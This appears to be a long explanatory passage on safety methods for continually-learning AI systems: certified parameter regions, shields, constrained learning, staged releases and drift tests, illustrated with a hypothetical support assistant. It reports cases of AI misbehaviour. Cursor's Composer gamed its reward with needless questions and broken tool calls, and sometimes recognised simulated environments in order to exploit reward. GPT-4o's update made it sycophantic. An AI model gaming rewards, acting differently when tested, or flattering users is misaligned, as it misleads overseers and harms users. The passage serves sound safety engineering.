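The software alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting λ. If the worst possible error is above the limit, λ rises, which shrinks the box. If the error is below the limit, λ falls, which lets the box grow. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct answer instead. The certificate depends only on a final check that uses actual accuracy.

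A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In the two-weight example, the box passes if the permitted movements r₁ and r₂ satisfy 2r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1.5. Equal movements of 0.5 meet this limit, but r₁ = 0.375 and r₂ = 0.75 give the largest box. If the next task requires moving the first weight by 0.5, only the smaller box allows it.

Over 1,000 rounds of search, the team's boxes kept growing, but the ones that best allowed a network to learn its next task appeared early. The search seems to have widened the ranges for weights that hardly affect the output while keeping the important weights almost fixed. The team therefore saves several boxes during the search. When an update arrives, they use the box nearest to it or the one that gives the lowest error on the new data.

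They also tried freezing some weights and enlarging the box only for the others, in a test where a network had to learn a second pair of handwritten digits after the first. With no weights frozen, it reached 20% accuracy on the second pair. When the team used sample data from the second pair to choose which weights to leave free, freezing 82.5% of the weights raised accuracy to 73%. Freezing 95% lowered it to 7% or less. Without that data, freezing half of the weights gave 14%, and the best result was 39%, with 5% frozen. Results varied widely between the 15 runs, but the large difference between choosing with and without the data suggests that a company should have some idea of what the model will learn next when it decides what to freeze.

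### Keeping updates inside the region

Once the box exists, engineers can use any training method. After each step, they move every parameter that has left its range to the nearest end of that range. In the example, training might produce the weights (0.2, 0.9). The first must be at least 0.5, so projection changes the weights to (0.5, 0.9), with a score of 1.9. The weights (0.2, 0.9) would have passed with a score of 1.3, so a box can block harmless changes.

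When the model has learned a second task, it needs a box for that task too. Suppose the weights are now (1.2, 0.3), and the new task requires a score of at least 0.9 on the input (2, −1). The current score is 2.1, and moving each weight by up to 0.4 can lower it to exactly 0.9. To protect both tasks, the weights must stay in the overlap of the two boxes:

| Weight | First task | Second task | Both |
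|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Second | 0 to 1 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 |

Each new task can only shrink the overlap, so the model gradually loses its ability to learn. If engineers have kept data from the earlier tasks, they can compute a new box around the current weights that covers all the tasks. In the hardest digit test, where the network had to tell all the digits apart, doing this with 15,000 old examples gave better results than A-GEM, which uses old examples to project gradients.

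### Allowing for sampling error

The calculation proves something about the examples in the test, and the company cares about all similar conversations. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for the difference with Hoeffding's inequality. For an error rate measured on N random examples, the margin at 95% confidence is:

√(ln 20 / (2N))

With 2,000 examples, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. The support company's limit for disclosures is 0.5%, so a box would fail to qualify even if none of its 2,000 attempts produced a possible disclosure. It would need about 60,000 attempts without one.

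For rare events, this inequality requires more attempts than necessary. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes needs only about 600, because a true disclosure rate of 0.5% would produce no disclosures in 600 attempts only 5% of the time. The attempts must produce no disclosures at any setting in the box, which is much harder to achieve than no disclosures in the current model. The company also needs fresh examples for the final check, because the search may have fitted the box to the examples it used.

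### How large a model the method can handle

The experiments covered only small networks or small parts of larger ones. For handwritten digits, the team certified a whole network with two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one further layer. For photographs, they used ResNet18, a standard image network, but after the first task they trained and certified only its final classifier. The tests with language models covered a single linear layer, which took its inputs from large frozen models and classified texts, for example as hateful or not.

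Within these limits, the method often matched ordinary defences against forgetting. Its guarantees were strong enough to be informative, though the guaranteed accuracy was sometimes well below the models' actual accuracy. In a timing test on two digit tasks, training took 16 seconds without the method and 43 seconds with it, including 13 seconds to compute the region.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method can in principle handle models of any size, but acknowledge that the ranges become looser in deeper and wider networks. In deep networks, the early layers may be almost frozen. The standard calculation also requires activation functions that never decrease as their input rises, and many language models use ones that do.

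Even for a single wide layer, the certificate lets each weight move only slightly. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, and its score is 2 above the required minimum. If every weight may move by up to r, the score can fall by as much as 4,096 × r, so r can be at most about 0.0005. A real update would rarely push every weight in the worst direction, but the certificate has to cover that case.

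### Certified regions in reinforcement learning

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same kind of box for reinforcement learning. The test examples pose an extra problem here because a changed model acts differently and so reaches situations that the old model never reached. The researchers avoid this problem by listing every situation in which at least one action is unsafe. This requires a finite number of situations and a rule that labels the unsafe actions in each.

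Everywhere in the box, the most probable action must be safe. Suppose two actions in a situation are safe. If their combined probability is above 2/3, at least one has a probability above 1/3. The unsafe actions share less than 1/3, so none of them can be the most probable. For M safe actions, the threshold is M / (1 + M). This condition is stricter than necessary, but the combined probability changes smoothly, so the software can use it to enlarge the box.

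The team tested the method on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player must cross a grid without falling into holes. A small network learned one map and then trained on another with the holes in different places. The team then retested it on the first map. They compared their method with unrestricted training and with EWC, the weighted distance penalty.

| Training on the second map | Dangerous squares with a safe choice, first map | Safe games, first map | Success, second map |
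|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With larger maps of 64 squares, SafeAdapt still made no unsafe choices on the first map, but its success rate on the second fell to 88%, while the other methods reached 100%. The 88% appears to come from seven successes in eight runs, since ten all-or-nothing runs can't average 88%.

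The guarantee covers only the first map, so it doesn't stop the player from falling into the new holes. It also assumes that the player always takes the most probable action, whereas language models usually choose at random according to their probabilities. If the only safe action has a probability of 0.4 and two unsafe ones have 0.3 each, the most probable action is safe, but choosing according to the probabilities is unsafe 60% of the time.

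### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the behaviour in its test. Even if the support company could certify that the assistant withholds account data from unverified callers, the assistant could still start promising refunds or insulting customers while its parameters stay inside the box. The company could add a test for each new concern, but every added test makes the box smaller.

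The company would also have to write the test as a calculation. This is easy for an image classifier, because each image has one correct label. But whether a reply discloses account data depends on hundreds of tokens, and each token changes the input for the next. A caller may also obtain the data in pieces over several replies. None of these studies certified behaviour of this kind.

The sampling argument depends on future inputs resembling the test examples. Inputs from ordinary customers may roughly do so, but attackers choose their words to get past the assistant. An assistant with a certified disclosure rate of 0.5% could still fail every time against a particular wording if that wording was rare or absent in the sample. Attackers who find it can use it in every call.

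### Restrictions for the support assistant

If the assistant has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, the company can't certify a region for the whole model, because the ranges would be too loose to leave room for learning. It can still use the coarser methods, and it can certify something smaller.

The company freezes the first 16 layers and trains a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the others. It doesn't rely on the adapter to protect refusals, so it keeps the nightly disclosure test as strict as before.

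The four-week trial can also test a penalty like RefusalGuard's on the adapter's changes to the activations. General refusal directions may not help much, because the assistant has to refuse a request from an unverified caller but help a verified caller with the same request. The company therefore collects pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the caller passed verification, and computes a direction to protect from version 1's activations, in the same way as for preventive steering.

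Nobody has shown that this distinction lies in one direction or a few. Kaczér and colleagues found that penalizing all activation changes had almost no effect on misalignment, so the company should expect little benefit from its penalty until its own trial shows otherwise. In that trial, it trains copies with and without the penalty on the same data, and it keeps the penalty only if it lowers disclosures without making the assistant turn away more verified customers. At each 90-day approval, the company recomputes the direction if it has updated the reference version.

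The frozen layers below a small classifier make it possible to certify the classifier, because its inputs for a given text never change. The classifier reads the activations at layer 16 and estimates whether a caller is asking for account data, so that the software can require verification. It is one linear layer with about 4,000 weights, similar to the text classifiers that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified. It can learn to recognize new ways of asking for account data while its weights stay in a box that guarantees its accuracy on known ones.

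When choosing this box, the company should consider which weights need room to change as well as the box's size. It identifies those weights using recent requests that the classifier missed, then checks the finished box on fresh examples. If the box is too small for the classifier to learn anything useful, the company can instead train the classifier without a box and test each new version, which is practical for a model this small.

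## Limiting what the system may output while it learns

The support company can certify a small classifier but not the assistant itself. It can still control which of the assistant's outputs take effect, no matter how the assistant's parameters change. Such limits matter most when a system learns by trying things out on real people, because its mistakes do harm before a nightly test can catch them.

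### Blocking forbidden outputs

The simplest limit is a mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden output to zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 100%. Suppose the assistant, when talking to an unverified caller, has a 50% chance of asking for verification, a 30% chance of explaining a setting and a 20% chance of opening the account record. Masking the last option raises the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%.

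A mask works well for actions that software can list, such as opening a record, but much less well for free text, because the assistant can word account data in too many ways to list. The company therefore masks the tool that opens records until the caller passes verification. The assistant can't leak data it never received. Some data may still reach it another way, such as through an old support ticket, so the company also keeps its check on outgoing replies.

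A shield blocks actions that break a rule immediately and also actions that would make breaking it unavoidable later. For example, a robot can change its speed by at most one square per step. It last moved two squares, and five free squares separate it from a wall. If it speeds up to three, two free squares remain. It must then move at least two squares in the next step and at least one in the step after that, so it hits the wall. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration, even though the next three squares are free. If the robot stays at two, it can slow to one and then stop before the wall.

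According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), engineers can build a shield without understanding the learning algorithm, because the shield depends only on the rule, a simplified model of the environment, and the inputs and outputs it monitors. Shielding also improved learning in most of the paper's experiments. But the shield's guarantee holds only if the model matches the environment. For example, the shield would let a robot crash on a slippery floor where the robot can't slow down as the model predicts.

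Even when predictions are accurate, detecting a dangerous action doesn't by itself supply a safe one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator to look ahead, which a real robot wouldn't have. Across eight combinations of robot model and test, the filter raised the share of safe trials by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination, the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%. The filter turned 122 of the 500 trials from unsafe to safe and seven from safe to unsafe, and more than a third of the trials were still unsafe with the filter.

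### An allowance for expected harm

Nobody can list every wrong answer in advance, so the company can't mask them all. It can instead set an allowance for how much harm the assistant may do on average. A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement-learning problem with such an allowance. Besides earning rewards, the system incurs costs for unsafe behaviour, and it has to solve this problem:

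maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Here d is the allowance. Engineers often handle the constraint with a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on the cost. The system learns to maximise reward − λ × cost, and the software adjusts the price after each round:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (measured cost − d))

η sets how quickly the price changes. If the cost exceeds the allowance, λ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes less worthwhile. If the cost is below the allowance, λ falls, but never below zero. The engineer chooses the allowance and doesn't have to guess a penalty that will achieve it.

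Suppose the support assistant tries out 400 experimental replies a day, and the company accepts that 5% of them, or 20, may fail. A failure here means a reply that leads to a complaint. Disclosures of account data don't belong in this allowance, because the company accepts none. Let λ start at 1 and η be 10:

| Day | Failures | Failure rate | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6% | 1.4 |
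| 3 | 12 | 3% | 1.2 |

The assistant has failed 68 times in three days, although the allowance was 60. The penalty for each failure changes only after failures have happened, so at best the method keeps failures within the limit on average over a long period. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) instead builds the limit into every update, but *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, describes CPO as maintaining the limit only approximately.

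The survey also warns that a limit on expected cost still permits individual violations. Because the limit applies to an average, the violations can all fall on one group. If 5% of users write in Portuguese and the assistant fails all of them but no one else, it still meets a 5% failure limit.

### Safety and forgetting in simulated robots

Most of the evidence on combining these constraints with continual learning comes from robots. Zhou and colleagues describe SafeVLA, which applies constrained learning to models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. They also describe a method that adds a penalty for changing important parameters. In tests on a real robot, this method kept average costs under control and reduced forgetting.

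*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results. The team simulated a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" that earned rewards for running but had to stay below a speed limit. At times the robots lost legs or got them back, and had to learn to run again. The team measured forgetting as the drop in reward when a robot returned to an earlier condition, relative to the reward it had gained by learning in that condition. They tracked safety with a penalty that rises whenever the robot exceeds the speed limit.

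| Method | Cheetah, forgetting | Cheetah, cost | Ant, forgetting | Ant, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.284 | 831 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| PPO with EWC and a fixed penalty | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 |

Reducing forgetting did not ensure safety. EWC, which protects important parameters, cut the ant's forgetting by more than half, yet its cost was no lower than with PPO alone. CPO forgot the most on both robots, but its cost was less than a tenth of PPO's. This is partly because forgetting is measured only by reward. Running fast earns reward, so a robot that remembers how to break the speed limit scores well. Similarly, a company that tests whether its assistant still answers old questions correctly would not learn from that test whether the assistant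 is safe.

The fixed penalty, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward, worked well here but did badly on a harder task, in which a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. With EWC and the penalty, the arm succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 89% for PPO and 85% for CPO. Its average cost was about a fifth of PPO's, but costs varied so much between runs that this ratio is unreliable. CPO's violations rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They rose again when the button task came back. These increases support the company's rule of running the disclosure test at every gate.

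Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The cheetah's results were identical, to the last digit, to those with no penalty. The team suggests that the penalty was too weak. A simpler explanation is that the measured cost is a fixed number, so its gradient is zero and it would not affect training at any weight. Engineers can catch this problem by checking that a safety term changes the updates.

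### Experimenting within a budget

A company with a reliable way of doing something can use it as a yardstick for experiments. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied a company that wants to explore new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it has to discover. A conservative bandit must also satisfy this constraint, which *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies after every choice:

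total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × number of choices × baseline reward

α is the share of the baseline's reward that the system may sacrifice. The procedure in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) has three steps:

1. Pick the option that looks best on an optimistic estimate, which favours options the system has rarely tried.
2. Check whether choosing it would keep the constraint.
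3. If so, choose it. Otherwise, use the baseline.

For the support assistant, the baseline is version 1's way of answering. Suppose it succeeds 99% of the time, so that 20,000 replies a day bring 19,800 successes and 200 failures. If 400 of those replies are experimental and fail 5% of the time instead of 1%, the expected number of additional failures is:

400 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 16

With α at 0.001, the company may lose up to 19.8 successes a day, and the experiment stays within that limit. An α of 0.01 would permit 198 more failures a day, nearly doubling the total.

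Each baseline reply adds 0.00099 successes to the budget, and each experimental reply with a 5% failure rate uses up about 0.039, so the system needs about 39 baseline replies for every experimental one. For an untried reply, the system has to allow for the chance that it always fails, so it must give 999 baseline replies before the first trial.

If unused budget carried over, then after 30 days without experiments the constraint would also let the assistant lose about 594 additional successes in a single day. The company therefore resets the budget every midnight.

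The same idea applies when the situation changes from one choice to the next. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the baseline is the company's existing strategy, whose reward may depend on the customer. Longer interactions are harder to handle. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the baseline may not immediately rebuild the budget, because earlier actions affect what happens next. If an experimental reply confuses a caller, version 1 may also fail when it takes over. The company therefore allows one experimental reply per conversation and counts any later complaint against the experiment.

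### A backup that takes over

The Simplex architecture, from control engineering, lets an unverified controller run a system as long as a verified backup could still keep it safe. The backup is usually simpler and performs less well, but engineers can analyse it completely. A monitor switches to the backup before the system leaves the set of states from which the backup can recover it.

In the wall example, the backup could be a program that only slows the robot down. A robot that has just moved three squares needs three more to stop, two in the next step and one in the step after. If three free squares remain and the monitor switches to the backup one step late, the robot may already have used them. The monitor therefore has to check where the learned controller's next action would lead and allow for its own delay.

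The learned controller can change every night without affecting the guarantee, as long as the monitor and the backup stay correct. Zhou and colleagues name two recent systems of this type, SOTER and Neural Simplex, and stress that both need a state from which recovery is possible and a backup that works from that state. Restoring an earlier controller doesn't undo physical changes, such as a broken motor or a change in the floor's friction.

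Replies have to be checked before they are sent because some harms can't be undone. For example, if the assistant sends account data to a stranger, restoring the system from a backup won't retrieve it.

### What happened in adaptive flight control

Aircraft provide the longest record of controllers that adjust themselves in service. The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, was one of the earliest to use one. One of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller that changed its own gain, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to a given error. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 raised the gain until it detected signs of instability and then lowered it, which kept the gain as high as possible throughout the flight. Pilots generally rated the X-15 with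 the MH-96 as highly as the other two, or higher.

On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up on its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. About a minute after launch, an electrical fault in an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's systems. The plane gradually turned away from its direction of flight and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, and Adams then had a good chance of landing. But the MH-96 had begun to oscillate and didn't reduce its gain. It drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, and the aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

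The original accident board concluded that Adams had let the plane turn because of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. In a later analysis, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr concluded instead that untested experimental equipment set off the accident, and that the flight could very probably have been recovered if ground control had ended the mission when malfunctions appeared. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments.

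Both investigations found that the MH-96 adaptive controller destroyed the aircraft, so the controller made the accident fatal but didn't start it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues think Adams forgot to switch it off when he took manual control, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. A safeguard is weak if it depends on an overloaded person remembering to use it, and the Simplex architecture avoids this by switching automatically.

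Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the crash in a simulation and then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design, which recovered. Their design takes account of the limits on the control surfaces. Suppose the controller asks for 40 degrees but the surface stops at 30. The aircraft then responds less than expected, and a controller that blames its own settings will push even harder. The modern design calculates how much of the error comes from the limit and learns only from the rest:

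error used for learning = measured error − error caused by the limit

The simulation is better evidence for the principle than for the team's claim that today's methods would have made every X-15 flight safe. The team assumed that the electrical fault made one control surface 80% less effective, and couldn't reproduce the recovery from the spin. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) reports a similar benefit for a simulated F-16 fighter, also without a flight test.

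L1 adaptive control separates the speed of learning from the speed of action. The controller updates its estimates of the aircraft's behaviour very fast, but filters rapid changes out of the resulting command. A simple filter is a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new command. If the command jumps between +10 and −10 at every step, the filter's output settles into swings of only about 0.5 in each direction. If the command stays at +10, the output rises from 0 to 9.3 after 25 steps. The filter therefore suppresses an oscillation like the MH-96's if it is fast enough, but a persistently wrong estimate still affects the output.

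NASA flew an L1 controller, designed by University of Illinois researchers, on a small, remotely piloted model of a transport aircraft. The university lists five series of flights between September 2009 and May 2011. The designers added the adaptive part to a non-adaptive system that provided basic stability in pitch and roll. In June 2010 the team took the aircraft beyond a stall, where the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot judged it well controllable there, and when the university wrote its account, no other control law had flown that aircraft in those conditions. The evidence comes from the designers' own reports and from an aircraft with no one on board, but the flights tested the controller in the conditions where a fixed one is most likely to fail.

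### Learning behind a filter

The check on the assistant's replies distorts learning much as the stop at 30 degrees does, because the assistant gets feedback on the replies callers receive, not on its drafts. Suppose the check replaces every draft that discloses account data with a refusal. The assistant then gets the same rating whether its draft discloses the data or refuses, so the ratings don't teach it to refuse by itself. Training on other subjects can make drafts that disclose data more common without anybody noticing.

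For example, a check might miss one disclosing draft in 100. If the system makes 20 attempts a day and the share that disclose rises from 0.2% to 50%, the expected time between disclosures falls from about seven years to ten days. The live service looks as safe as before until the first disclosure gets through.

Engineers report this kind of dependence in robots too. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a system trained with a filter may perform badly without it, though the paper doesn't consider this a problem if the filter always stays on. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), however, a system trained without regard to its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, forcing the filter to intervene repeatedly. The paper recommends using the same filter in training and in service. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) does this,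 and reports that the robot learns strategies that avoid needless interventions because it experiences the effects of each one.

*FAITH* (2026) also trains through the filter but adds no safety penalty to the reward, so safety and task performance don't compete. It trains the filter separately, using stored examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations. Without these, the filter's training data would contain fewer dangerous cases as the robot improved, and the filter might stop recognising them. The support company should likewise keep old drafts that contain disclosures when it updates the check on replies.

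A correction can itself cause failures. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) compared two ways of protecting people near a robot. One pushed the robot away from danger, often into positions that weren't in its training data and that it couldn't recover from. The other slowed the robot along its planned path and had a 51% higher task success rate in simulation. On real robots, the success rate was about 80% with or without this second method. For the assistant, the equivalent of slowing down is a replacement reply in its usual style that leads back to verification, because an abrupt error message would leave it in a conversation unlike any it has learned from.

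Whether to train a system to rely on its filter depends on how reliable the filter is. A robot can reasonably rely on a filter based on a good physical model. A check that reads free text will miss some disclosures, so the assistant must also learn to refuse without it. The company can teach this by using the correct refusal as the training answer whenever the check blocks a draft. *Safety Filtering While Training* describes a similar option for robots, where the robot stores the filter's safe action instead of its own.

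### Output limits for the support assistant

The company allows at most 400 experimental replies a day, all about how to use the product. It spreads them over the day because complaints arrive with a delay. It stops the experiment at the 23rd failure. At a true failure rate of 5%, chance alone would end the experiment early on about one day in four. If it ends early much more often than that, the new replies are probably worse than the company assumed.

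The log records both what the assistant drafted and what the caller received. Zhou and colleagues recommend this for robots, because frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe system. If the check catches two disclosing drafts in a day, the software switches all conversations to version 1 and stops the experiments. A model at the change plan's limit of 0.5% would trigger this by chance about once every seven months. If the rate of disclosing drafts jumped to 10%, the software would have about a 61% chance of switching on the first day.

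Version 1 has passed tests, but nobody has proved it safe, so it doesn't fully qualify as a Simplex backup. If version 1's draft also discloses information it shouldn't, the software sends callers with account questions to a person.

The check also blocks some harmless drafts, and customers can't complain about an answer they never saw. So each week a staff member reads a sample of blocked drafts and marks those that should have been sent. The company may use these to correct the check, but it doesn't loosen the check just to reduce the number of interventions in the log, because more disclosures would then reach callers.

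## Testing, releasing and reversing each update

Limits on output protect callers from a bad version of the support assistant, but the company still has to decide every morning whether the night's version should replace the one in service. It makes that decision 365 times a year, so it follows a fixed procedure:

1. Save a checkpoint before training and another after it.
2. Run the fixed tests on the new version, with the check on outgoing replies turned off.
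3. Compare the results with those of version 1 and of the version now in service.
4. Release the new version to a small share of callers.
5. Watch how those callers fare.
6. Extend the release to everyone, or reverse it.

A checkpoint that contains only the parameters is enough to restore the service, but not to resume training exactly where it stopped. The company therefore also saves the Adam optimizer's two running averages for each parameter, the list of training conversations, and the prompts and software that went live with the version. For an adapter with 20 million parameters, the parameters and averages take up about 0.24 gigabytes a night, or 88 gigabytes a year, so the company can keep every version.

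Comparing each update with the version in service reveals sudden faults and usually points to last night's data as the cause. Faults that have built up over months show up in the comparison with version 1, as they do for medical devices.

From six in the morning until noon, a random fifth of customer accounts get the new version. If 5,000 conversations take place in those hours, the new version handles 1,000 of them. Suppose callers normally ask for a human in 10% of conversations, and the company reverses the release if they ask in 130 or more of the 1,000. It would reverse a harmless version about once in two years. It would detect a rise to 15% about 97% of the time, but a rise to 12% only 18% of the time.

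This stage hardly tests the assistant's refusals, because 1,000 conversations contain only about one attempt to obtain account data. The company has to rely on the fixed tests for rare dangers.

### What a nightly test can detect

A smaller test than the support company's makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose another company runs 300 disclosure tests a night on an assistant that fails 1% of them, and sets an alarm at eight failures. If the tests are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures is:

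(number of ways to choose k tests out of 300) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for eight or more failures gives the chance of an alarm. At a true failure rate of 1%, the alarm goes off on about 1% of nights, or four times a year. At 5%, it goes off on about 98% of nights, so the test will almost certainly catch a sudden collapse.

Slow drift is much harder to detect. If the failure rate rises by 0.011 percentage points a night, it goes from 1% to 5% in a year. The expected number of failures rises by only 0.03 a night, while chance alone typically changes the count by two or three from one night to the next, so a company that compares each version only with its predecessor won't notice the drift. The fixed alarm at eight failures goes off more and more often, but it takes about six months before it goes off on two nights in three, and by then the failure rate has tripled.

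Adding up the results over a month works better. In 30 nights, the company runs 9,000 tests, and an unchanged assistant fails about 90 of them. An alarm set at 119 failures would go off by chance in about one month in 500. In the second month of the drift, the expected number of failures is 135, so the alarm has a 92% chance of going off. The company would then find the drift when the true failure rate was about 1.7%.

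The support company needs monthly totals too. Version 1 disclosed data in 4 of 2,000 attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. The company therefore runs version 1 through the test 30 times before launch. Suppose it discloses data 120 times in 60,000 attempts, a rate of 0.2%. If a later version's rate rises to 0.3%, the nightly limit of 10 disclosures will block it on only about 4% of nights. A monthly alarm set at 155 disclosures has a 97% chance of going off.

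These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested models on several paraphrases of each question and found that the similarity between paraphrases increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. With a threefold increase, 2,000 attempts give about as much information as 670 independent ones. The company should therefore write many different attempts instead of rewording a few.

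Kaplan also points out how many replies it takes to compare two low rates. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate p from a rate q, a tester needs about this many independent replies from each version:

7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 replies per version. Distinguishing version 1's rate of 0.2% from the change plan's limit of 0.5% takes about 6,000, or three nights of testing.

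### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Jackson and colleagues describe a similar procedure that Cursor runs several times a day on Composer, its coding model. Software in the code editor records how users react to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the new version through several sets of tests, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real programming tasks. If Cursor finds no significant decline, it releases the version. The cycle takes about five hours.

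Cursor works this fast mainly to keep the training data on-policy or nearly so. User reactions are a noisy signal, and the company needs large batches to make any progress. Older data would make progress harder and make it more likely that training pushes a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the gains with A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error.

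Cursor had already used the method on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, says it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step. He gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

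0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the suggestion has at least a 25% chance of being right. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the benefit came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected.

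A similar incentive led Composer to exploit its reward. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Under Tab's reward, for example, an edit with a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.05, while a question would earn 0. Some questions are useful, but nothing in Composer's reward stopped the model from asking more and more of them. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through its monitoring and changed the reward.

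In the other exploit, Composer avoided the penalty for failing by producing broken tool calls, because Cursor discarded those examples. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the company found the exploit.

They argue that a model's cheating is less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulation, because users who want to get work done will object. This is plausible for broken tool calls and needless questions, which get in the user's way. But users' objections offer no protection against behaviour that users enjoy.

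Cursor has also continued to find exploits in simulated training. In May, it warned that training on more synthetic tasks had led to more reward hacking, which it diagnosed with agentic monitoring tools, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announcement adds that existing benchmarks don't measure communication style or effort well, although both matter to users.

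Fixed tests are also less informative if the model can recognise them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks to earn more reward. The support company can reduce this risk by basing its test attempts on transcripts of real attackers and using the same prompts and formatting as the live service.

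### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Many users liked the update at first, but it made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes flattery as well as replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

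The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

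Before release, OpenAI put the update through tests on fixed datasets, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts and a small A/B test. The results on the fixed datasets were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no test that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and released the update.

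The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

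OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or based on testers' judgement. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

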